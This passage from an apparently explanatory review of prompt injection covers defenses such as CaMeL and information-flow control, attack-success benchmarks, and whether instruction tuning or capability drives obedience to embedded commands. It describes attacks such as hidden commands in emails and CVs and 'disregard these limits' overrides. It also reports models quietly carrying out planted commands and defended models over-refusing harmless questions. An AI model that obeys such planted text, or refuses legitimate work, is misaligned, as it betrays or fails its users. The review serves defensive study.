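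This argument is sound, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It shows that training gives no guarantee, not that every model has a working attack or that an attacker could find one with reasonable effort. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), calling prevention impossible in general, though he adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

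### Restricting what the assistant can do

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. He likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A supplier has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has read the supplier's email can still summarise it but can no longer send mail, even to forward an invoice.

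The rule is blunt, because most of the text in a mailbox comes from other people, and an assistant that had read any of it could no longer send a reply. A more flexible approach is to let the assistant act, but to fix its plan before any untrusted text arrives. David C names work from 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. In outline, the invoice example would run like this:

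1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, obtains a summary and displays it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. A second model reads the email and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The software shows the summary to the user without passing it to the planning model.

The command in the email might spoil the summary, but it can't send the invoice, because the program has no step for sending mail and the model that reads the email can't add one.

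A request to send the invoice to the address in the supplier's email is harder, because the program now has to use something a stranger wrote. Here the software can use information-flow control, which attaches a label to every value to record where it came from. A value calculated from two others inherits the restrictions on both:

label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as each of the two. An address copied from the email therefore stays untrusted even after a model reformats it. Before the software sends anything, trusted code that no wording in the email can change checks the labels against a policy. The policy might let an invoice go to an untrusted address only if the user confirms it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES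 that also uses information-flow control.

### The cost in completed tasks

These checks can stop legitimate work. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, when its policy checks are turned on. Banking is probably a demanding case, since paying an honest bill and paying a fraudulent one both mean sending money to an account named in a document.

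Garby and Gordon also find existing systems of this kind hard to trust, because developers easily make mistakes where data enter or leave the tracking system, and deliberate exceptions are hard to audit. They therefore designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every calculation step passes the labels on, and they proved that this tracking is sound.

An agent written in the language, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, or about 0.15%. The large loss in CaMeL therefore seems to come partly from its particular design, and other designs may avoid it. However, the result covers only one group of tasks, and a proof about labels protects the user only against the flows the policy forbids.

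Some useful work doesn't fit the design. A coding assistant that has to build a downloaded project can't plan every step in advance, because the steps are in the build notes. The same applies when a user asks an assistant to read an email and do what it asks. The developer can let untrusted text shape the plan, which gives up much of the protection, or ask the user to approve each step. Users who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading them.

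Limits on tools also don't stop an attack that changes the model's answer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model needs no special privileges to give the wrong score, since scoring CVs is the task it was given. A person could check the scores, but that would remove much of the reason for using a model.

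### The developers' reply

The companies that build these assistants don't claim that their defenses are guaranteed to work. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The developers argue that models have become much more resistant, and that other safeguards catch much of what gets past the model. These safeguards include programs that screen incoming text, monitors that watch the assistant's actions, and requests for the user's approval.

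The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts. Anthropic published these results in July 2026 with its model Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
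| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is more often than a series of 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not necessarily much more resistant. Anthropic published this comparison, which its own model won, but the benchmark comes from an outside company, Gray Swan. Gray Swan has also run a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

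Anthropic tests browser assistants separately, in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card (its report on tests of a new model), wrote that 31.5% of attack attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded with the model's reasoning on and no safeguards. Adding safeguards cut the rate to 0.5%. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations a browser assistant meets, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still be consistent with that result.

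Safeguards did much less for an earlier model in another setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 card, reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches, compared with nearly all of them in the browser test, so a developer can't assume that one product's figure holds for another.

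OpenAI has published less that bears on determined attackers. Its GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 reports a robustness score from tests of known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. That score doesn't measure how well the model resists someone who revises the attack, so the Gray Swan results are a better guide. They don't include a Google model, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier comparison, from 2025, that included Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and attacks on rival models succeeded at rates as high as 92%.

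The July figures predate Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but also describes the model as more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. Anthropic released two more models in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

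### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the arithmetic behind Willison's objection, since even a small p gives a large total once n is large enough. Real results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. These are the Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5, a model from 2025:

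| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Attackers succeed in the easy ones within a few attempts, leaving those where the model resists well. After 100 attempts, the attacks had still failed in 37% of cases. That is far better than the formula predicts, but an assistant that fails in 63% of cases against a persistent attacker is hardly safe.

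Guo and colleagues collected more detailed evidence on persistent attackers by testing GPT-5-Mini before and after their hierarchy training. They hired 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high-school diploma to a PhD, and asked them to revise their attacks after seeing how the model responded. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. One type of task was to make the model reveal a secret PIN.

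Workers received base pay, and those who succeeded on a combination also split a bounty. The bounty was $30 for each worker assigned to the combination, usually 17 people, for a total of $510. This gave workers a reason to persist with hard tasks and to keep successful attacks to themselves.

In a third version of the system, the trained model also acted as a monitor. It checked each response for violations of the instruction hierarchy, and an attack that it caught counted as a failure. The last column gives the prediction for independent attempts:

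| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt | Predicted success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 0.015 | 39% |
| After hierarchy training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.004 | 19% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.002 | 8% |

For GPT-5-Mini, the prediction is 1 − 0.985³³, or about 39%, which is close to the reported rate. For the trained model it is 1 − 0.996⁵², or about 19%, well above the reported 11.7%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a rate of 0.0035 per attempt would give about 17%.

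Differences between tasks could explain much of the gap. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.004, but after 52 attempts on every task, testers would have succeeded on only about 9% of them. Some testers are also better attackers than others, and the number of attempts varied around the average.

The figures per attempt also can't come from simply dividing successes by attempts. For the trained model, 0.117 divided by 52.39 (the unrounded average) is about 0.002, half the reported 0.004. The researchers may have calculated a rate for each task and then averaged the rates, which gives more weight to quick successes. If one worker succeeds on the fifth attempt and stops while another fails 95 times, they have one success in 100 attempts, or 1%, but the average of their individual rates, 20% and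 0%, is 10%. With the simple ratios, the formula predicts about 31% for the original model and 11% for the trained one, slightly below the reported rates.

By either measure, attacks became much harder. If each successful task counts as one success, the workers needed about 91 attempts per success against the original model and about 450 against the trained one. The monitor's contribution is less certain, because the drop from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1% means about 19 successes instead of 31, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The tasks were also artificial conflicts between ranked messages, so the rates don't apply directly to commands in email.

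Guo and colleagues then trained another model to attack the finished system. The attacker's success rate was low at first but rose as it trained, more slowly when the monitor was on. Against fixed attacks, most of the extra safeguards they tried added little to the trained model's robustness and made it less capable. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks might therefore have dropped the monitor, even though it helped against an attacker that learned.

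The acceptable attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how much harm one success does. Anthropic reported progress with Claude for Chrome against an automated attacker that adapts its attempts, but PYMNTS notes that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. If strangers send 10,000 malicious emails to an assistant's users, a 1% rate means 100 successes, which might be tolerable if each one spoils a summary but not if each one empties a bank account.

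Developers can also reduce the number of attempts. David C points out that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one in progress. He advises developers to log these failures and respond early. This works best when all the attempts reach one company's systems, and less well when an attacker can practise on a private copy of the model. He says a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

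## Does the tendency come from instruction tuning, and do stronger models obey more?

Whether embedded commands become less of a problem as models improve depends partly on why models obey them. People often conflate the claim that instruction tuning creates the tendency to obey with the claim that models better at following instructions obey more embedded commands. Either claim can be true without the other. If tuning creates the tendency and later training removes it, the newest models might be the best at following their users' instructions and the least likely to obey embedded commands. If pretraining creates the tendency, a developer could skip instruction tuning and still have the problem.

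### What pretrained models can already do

A pretrained model often won't answer a bare question. But if the text begins by describing a conversation with a helpful assistant and stops where the assistant should reply, the most likely continuation is an answer, because the training data contain many interviews and forum threads. A model that can recognise a conversation in an improvised layout probably doesn't rely only on the official role tags, which may be one reason why special tokens haven't solved the problem of embedded commands.

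Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how little training it takes to bring this ability out. They trained models on 1,030 examples of good responses with the instructions deleted, so the loss became −log p(response | empty text). The models could learn what good responses look like, but not how they relate to instructions. In a separate experiment, they kept the inputs but trained each model on a single narrow task.

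An automated judge then compared each model's responses to ordinary requests with those of the same model after normal instruction tuning. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time:

| Training | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
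| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on responses alone came close to the normally tuned ones. Training on most of the narrow tasks also produced models that worked as general assistants to some extent. The models trained on mathematics gave fairly normal answers to other requests, although they tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as they did when solving maths problems. Only the models trained on chess failed as general assistants, answering almost everything with a chess game.

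Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the untuned models already connected instructions with suitable responses. They took pairs of instructions and tested how often

p(own response | instruction) > p(other instruction's response | instruction)

This held 80.4% of the time for the untuned Llama and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so tuning had not taught the connection. In a final experiment, instead of training the model, the researchers adjusted its probabilities with three hand-written rules, which made long responses more likely to end, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons.

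These results are evidence against the claim that instruction tuning creates obedience from nothing. The models followed instructions after training on data that contained no commands, so the loss couldn't have rewarded them for carrying commands out. The results also make it more plausible that pretraining inclines models to obey everyone, a possibility that the argument about training rewards left open.

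However, Hewitt and colleagues tested only ordinary requests in the user's message, not embedded commands. A model could learn from pretraining to answer questions in a conversation without learning to act on a command in somebody's email. The untuned models also did very badly, even with the same role tags as the others, so a model still needs some further step before it uses the ability regularly. Both models are old and small. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instruction-tuning examples, although OLMo's developers had not deliberately added any and its results were similar.

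The comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after tuning, described earlier, is more direct because it used injected commands. The pretrained version obeyed more than twice as often as the tuned one, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning created the tendency. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and developers now often mix instruction examples into pretraining, so even a "pretrained" model may have had some instruction tuning. Tuned models have usually also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, and any of these stages could have lowered the rate.

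### Models tuned for a single task

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that a model can't follow instructions until it has been tuned to. If so, a developer who needs only summaries of product reviews could avoid prompt injection by training a pretrained model to turn reviews into summaries, without giving it an instruction.

They did this for seven tasks, including translation, code summaries and spotting toxic comments. For each task they collected about 400 inputs, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the responses, and trained davinci-002, a pretrained OpenAI model, on the pairs. The trained models' responses were within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in quality. They then added commands to output a fixed word at the beginning, middle or end of the test inputs. The most successful commands worked 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than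 0.5% of the time against the single-task models. Across all the tests of the single-task models, the command worked in two of 23,400 inputs.

The scoring slightly favoured the defence, since an attack counted as successful only if the model output nothing but the word. But when the researchers read the responses to 3,900 of the attacked news articles, they found only four partial successes. The method clearly worked as a defence for narrow applications against these 2023 attacks.

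The comparison between GPT-3.5-Turbo and davinci-002 is weaker evidence about the cause, because they are different models and one received an instruction with each input while the other received only the input. Piet and colleagues expected that the same narrow training would fail to protect a model that was already instruction-tuned, but they didn't test it. If such a model resisted just as well, the protection would come from the narrow training rather than the absence of instruction tuning.

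That looks more likely now than it did in 2023, because Hewitt and colleagues found that a narrowly trained model can still follow general instructions, which contradicts the assumption behind Jatmo. Both their results and Jatmo's can be right. Their model kept to its narrow task when a request resembled its training data and behaved like a general assistant when it didn't. A command embedded in a set of product reviews is surrounded by reviews, so the input still looks like the training data and the model writes its summary. Jatmo's two failures fit this explanation, because they came from a command much longer than the reviews around it. A simple test would be to give one of Jatmo's models a command with no reviews.

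So the evidence best supports the view that models learn to link commands with responses during pretraining, and that almost any tuning towards helpful responses, including instruction tuning, is enough to make them use that link.

### Early evidence that stronger models obeyed more

In 2023 and 2024, some researchers argued that prompt injection would get worse as models improved, because a model that is better at following instructions would also be better at following injected ones. The main evidence comes from two studies from that period, both of which tested models that developers have long since replaced.

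Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, gave eight models a user's question and a passage that contained the answer. At the end of the passage, they added a second question that the passage also answered. For example, the user might ask which actor played a character in a film, and the added question might be what the actor's occupation was. In the system message, they told the models to ignore any instructions in the passage. They drew 1,000 cases from each of four public question sets.

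They used two measures. If A is a model's accuracy on the user's question without the planted one, A′ its accuracy on the user's question with the planted one present, and B its accuracy on the planted question, then

performance drop = (A − A′) / A

instruction discrimination = A′ / (A′ + B)

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of users' questions when the passage contains no other question. When the passage contains a second question, the model correctly answers the user's question 60% of the time and the second question 20% of the time. Its performance drops by 20/80, or 25%, and its discrimination score is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. A robust model has a small drop and a high discrimination score.

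The table compares the models' robustness with their scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary requests:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Robustness to the planted question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | Among the three best |
| Claude 2 | 91.4% | Among the three best |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.0% | Among the three best |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | Middle |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 81.1% | Middle |
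| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.7% | Poor |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | Among the two worst |
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | Among the two worst |

There is no clear relationship between how well a model follows ordinary requests and how well it ignores a planted question. The model that followed requests best was poor at ignoring the question. Zephyr, which followed requests nearly as well as Claude 2, was the worst at ignoring it, and Alpaca did badly at both.

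Li and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that models with a better understanding of context tend to be easier to compromise. They base this on a further experiment, in which they added a phrase to strengthen the planted question. The three most robust models then lost much more accuracy, while the least robust hardly changed. But a model that already answers the planted question most of the time has little accuracy left to lose, so the experiment doesn't show that better models are more vulnerable.

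The planted question did the most damage when it came at the end of the passage, especially in the weaker models, and most models did better when the user's own question came after the passage. Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker models were simply completing the last part of the text, as pretraining teaches models to do.

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) found stronger evidence of a link with capability in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They built a benchmark, BIPIA, from emails, news articles, tables and programming questions, and ran 25 models on 86,250 test inputs containing embedded commands. They measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. A model's rating correlated with its attack success rate at 0.64 overall and 0.66 on text tasks, but at about zero on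 code. GPT-4 had both the highest rating and the highest attack success rate, 31%, against an average of 12%.

Much of that correlation comes from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The published figures for the other 23 models give a correlation of only about 0.40. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating but obeyed 8% of the commands, fewer than the much weaker Dolly.

Yi and colleagues also found that commands worked best at the end of the text, but they suggest a different reason, which is that most instructions in tuning data may come at the end, so models learn to expect them there. Models obeyed about 20% of the commands in articles they had to summarise, where nothing followed the article, but only 6% to 8% in the three text tasks that ended with the user's question. Both explanations fit these figures. Testing the same model before and after tuning could distinguish between them, because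 only an effect of the tuning data should be absent before tuning.

### Obeying and being able to obey

Attack success rates can also make stronger models look more obedient than they are. If a model that can't carry out a command for its user can't carry it out for a stranger either, then

attack success rate = control rate × share of those commands it obeys when they are embedded

If a weak model can carry out 30% of the commands and obeys 40% of those when they appear in a document, its attack success rate is 12%. A strong model that can carry out 95% and obeys 25% of those would have a rate of about 24%, twice as high, even though it ignores a larger share of the embedded commands it can carry out.

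Neither BIPIA's rates nor Li and colleagues' discrimination score corrects for a model's ability, and the discrimination score rises if a model is too weak to answer the planted question. But ability doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 still did much worse than GPT-3.5 on the separation score, which does correct for it. So OpenAI's stronger model probably did have some tendency to obey more in 2023, but even then the evidence for a general rule was thin.

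### Public competitions and later comparisons

Since 2025 the correlations have been weak and in the opposite direction. Gray Swan has held several public competitions in which anyone can try to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Claude models were the most robust. Participants could type attacks directly as well as embed them, so the competition didn't measure only obedience to embedded commands.

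*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models working with tools, code or a computer screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final response. Participants could see the model's replies and revise their attacks.

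Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, compared with 13 for Opus. These rates are lower than in many automated tests partly because they include every exploratory attempt. The attackers could see far more of the conversation than a stranger sending an email could.

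Attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.74 and 0.29, so the result rules out a strong tendency for better models to obey more but doesn't establish the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, larger models did better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability, and note that the earlier competition's results also suggested this.

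They also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the original models and two more. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked against Opus. This suggests that the models share a weakness but differ in how hard it is to exploit. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the added models, obeyed 16% of the commands, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a large improvement within one family, but the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the older Gemini and none developed against the newer one.

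Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower rate in a later round wouldn't by itself show that models had improved.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, provide a more recent comparison with fixed attacks. They gave 19 models 40 long tasks on a computer's command line, such as repairing software or organising files, and planted commands in the files and messages that the models would meet along the way. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. These are some of the models:

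| Model | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% |

Three models each completed 92.5% of the tasks, but their attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 41.9%. The two weakest models in the table completed equally few tasks, and their attack success rates also differed widely. The correlation between attack success rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, was −0.28. Model size did not consistently predict obedience either. The larger model obeyed less in the Llama and Gemma families, but Qwen2.5-32B obeyed more than Qwen2.5-14B.

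GPT-5's failures show that a model can be competent and still obey planted commands. It often treated a planted command as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. GPT-4o mini, which judged the runs, tended to miss successful attacks. A separate program that looked for traces of the attack put GPT-5.4 at 19.6%, still below GPT-5's 25.8%.

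The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own setup, using the same models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked. Some would have failed on a second try anyway, as some did when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models. Still, a ranking of models from one setup may not hold in another.

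### Is hierarchy training the reason?

The change since 2023 may have happened because developers began training their strongest models to rank instructions by source. Capability and resistance would then rise together because the same companies work on both. OpenAI's results for GPT-5-Mini fit this explanation, since this training greatly raised the model's resistance without making it better at science or mathematics.

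That shows what hierarchy training can do to one model on one test, but it doesn't explain the differences between companies. OpenAI used hierarchy training for GPT-4o mini in 2024, yet the model had the second-highest attack success rate of the 19 in INFUSE. Meta's SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B resisted nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo but was among the more vulnerable models in the public competition. Perhaps the early training was too narrow, or human attackers found weaknesses that the benchmark's attacks had missed.

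Other differences could matter as much. Companies train their models against attacks collected from competitions and their own testers, which is different from teaching them a general ranking of sources. Safety training may also play a part. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI differed tenfold on the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, but neither company has published enough about its training data to explain the gap.

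One result suggests that the change is more in what models do by default than in what they can do. On a subset of tasks where attacks worked especially well, Nguyen and colleagues added an explicit warning against following embedded commands, and average attack success across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The models could evidently ignore many of the commands they normally obeyed. But the warning also made Gemma-3-12B 17 points worse at its users' tasks.

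### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much the training data matter, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on data that differ only in how often the good response ignores an embedded command. OLMo would suit this because its developers didn't knowingly include instruction-tuning data in its pretraining.

One design would use 20,000 training items, each with a document, a task and one extra command. In a share f of the items, the command would be in the document and the response would ignore it. In the rest, the same kind of command would be part of the user's request and the response would carry it out. Every version of the training set would then contain the same tasks, documents and number of commands. Researchers could set f at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, place the commands at random positions, and train each version several times.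 They would measure the attack success rate, the control rate and over-refusal.

They should also test the pretrained model, with the text laid out as a conversation, and a version trained on responses alone. If instruction tuning creates the tendency, both of these models should obey few embedded commands, even where they can follow the same commands from a user. The version with f at 0 should obey many. If the tendency comes from pretraining, the version trained on responses alone should obey about as many as the version with f at 0.

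Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller models from the same family would test the effect of capability. If hierarchy training explains the change since 2023, larger models should obey more embedded commands than smaller ones when f is 0 and fewer when f is 20%. If capability alone brings resistance, larger models should obey fewer at every value of f.

Chen and colleagues' StruQ paper came close to testing part of this. It compared tuning without examples of ignored commands to tuning in which about a fifth of the items were such examples. But it also changed how the software marked the data, and testing only two proportions can't show whether one example in a thousand would have been enough.

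## Does trained resistance carry over to unfamiliar commands?

Training can make a model ignore nearly every embedded command in a test, but this doesn't show whether the model has learned to check who supplied the text or, as Ye and colleagues suspect, only to recognise commands like those in its training data. Recognising commands this way is a shortcut, because it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't make it right.

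Testers can look for shortcuts by changing the command and its source separately. Unlike a model that tracks the source, one that only recognises attacks might obey an unfamiliar order to delete a calendar entry in the supplier's email, or refuse the user's request to forward the invoice when it uses the email's wording.

### The same words from another source

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on data built according to Wallace and colleagues' description of hierarchy training. They first varied the source of a command. In 50 test cases, the system message told the assistant to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. The researchers then added an instruction to disregard these limits, either to the user's message or to the system message.

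The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the addition was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Without this training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training apparently made the model less sensitive to who wrote the instruction. The test is a little unfair, because a system message that sets a limit and then lifts it contradicts itself, so refusing may be sensible. But both versions of the model were given the same contradictory message, and only the untrained one refused much less often when the addition came from the developer instead of the user.

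In most hierarchy training, the attacks come only from the lower-ranked source, so a model can do well by learning what attacks look like. Wang and colleagues removed this possibility by training on harmless material and testing on attacks. Their training set had about 2,300 items covering 50 tasks, and each user message could be read either as material for the task or as a request. For example, the system message might be an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The good response is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

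They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, so the results are history. The test attacks came from online games in which players try to get past an assistant that guards a secret. These are the shares of attacks the model withstood:

| Attacks | Before training | After training | After training with swapped roles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, first set | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, second set | 0% | 86% | 94% |
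| Tensor Trust, extracting the secret | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The harmless data helped a great deal, but some of the remaining failures were odd. In one, the system message contained an instruction to check for a password, but the model followed the user's request to check some grammar instead. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given in system messages during training. The model seemed to have learned which tasks usually come from the developer, and to follow those tasks wherever they appeared. To test this, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. If the model had been tracking the source, it would have switched tasks, but its responses hardly changed.

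Adding swapped items to the training data produced the improvement in the last column. However, a model could still rely on the system message coming first, as it could with the reversed pairs in Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues' goal-goal conflicts.

When Wang and colleagues put a few general remarks before the task in their model's system message, accuracy on a simple password check fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the task did much less harm. Accuracy also fell as the task moved farther from the beginning when the researchers used blank filler instead of remarks, and when they left the text alone and changed only the numbers that tell the model where each token stands. They attribute this to the model giving special authority to whatever stood closest to the beginning and treating the developer's real task and the user's message as equals. This is a practical weakness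 because many developers open their system messages with general remarks.

### Changing the position numbers

More training data would have patched this shortcut too. Wang and colleagues included some in their comparisons, but they expected the model to find another shortcut, because the ordinary chat format marks the source too weakly. Strengthening the special tokens helped little. They therefore left a gap between the position numbers of the two messages:

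position of the i-th token = i in the system message, and i + d in the user message

If the system message occupies positions 0 to 8 and d is 512, the user's message starts at 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same, so the model can still read it normally. The software assigns the position numbers, so a stranger can't change them by writing different text.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on the original data, without swapped roles:

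| Attacks withstood | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, first set | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, second set | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the secret | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap also reduced the harm from remarks placed before the task, and lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks by at most two points. But the gains are uneven, and Llama still failed against most attempts to gain access. The experiments covered only one system message followed by one user message. A long conversation with many tool outputs would need a numbering scheme that keeps every source distinct, which the experiments did not test.

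### Rejecting harmless text

If a model recognises attacks by surface features, it should also reject harmless text that shares those features. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such mistakes in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign. These are also models from before 2025. The researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. These are the results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

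| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore an extra task in a document, so ignoring a second question isn't always a mistake. But both questions came from the same source, so a model that used the source to decide what to ignore would have treated them alike. The trained models had evidently learned to ignore whatever came later. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues had already fixed this in Meta-SecAlign, but Li and colleagues tested only the earlier version.

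Ye and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models detect injections through shallow cues such as matching words. The study's evidence about words is weaker than its evidence about position. On 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, the original Llama refused 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. The corresponding Mistral models refused 3, 17 and 0. The paper's headline figure, a rise in false refusals of up to 50 points, comes from a separate program that screens text before a model reads it.

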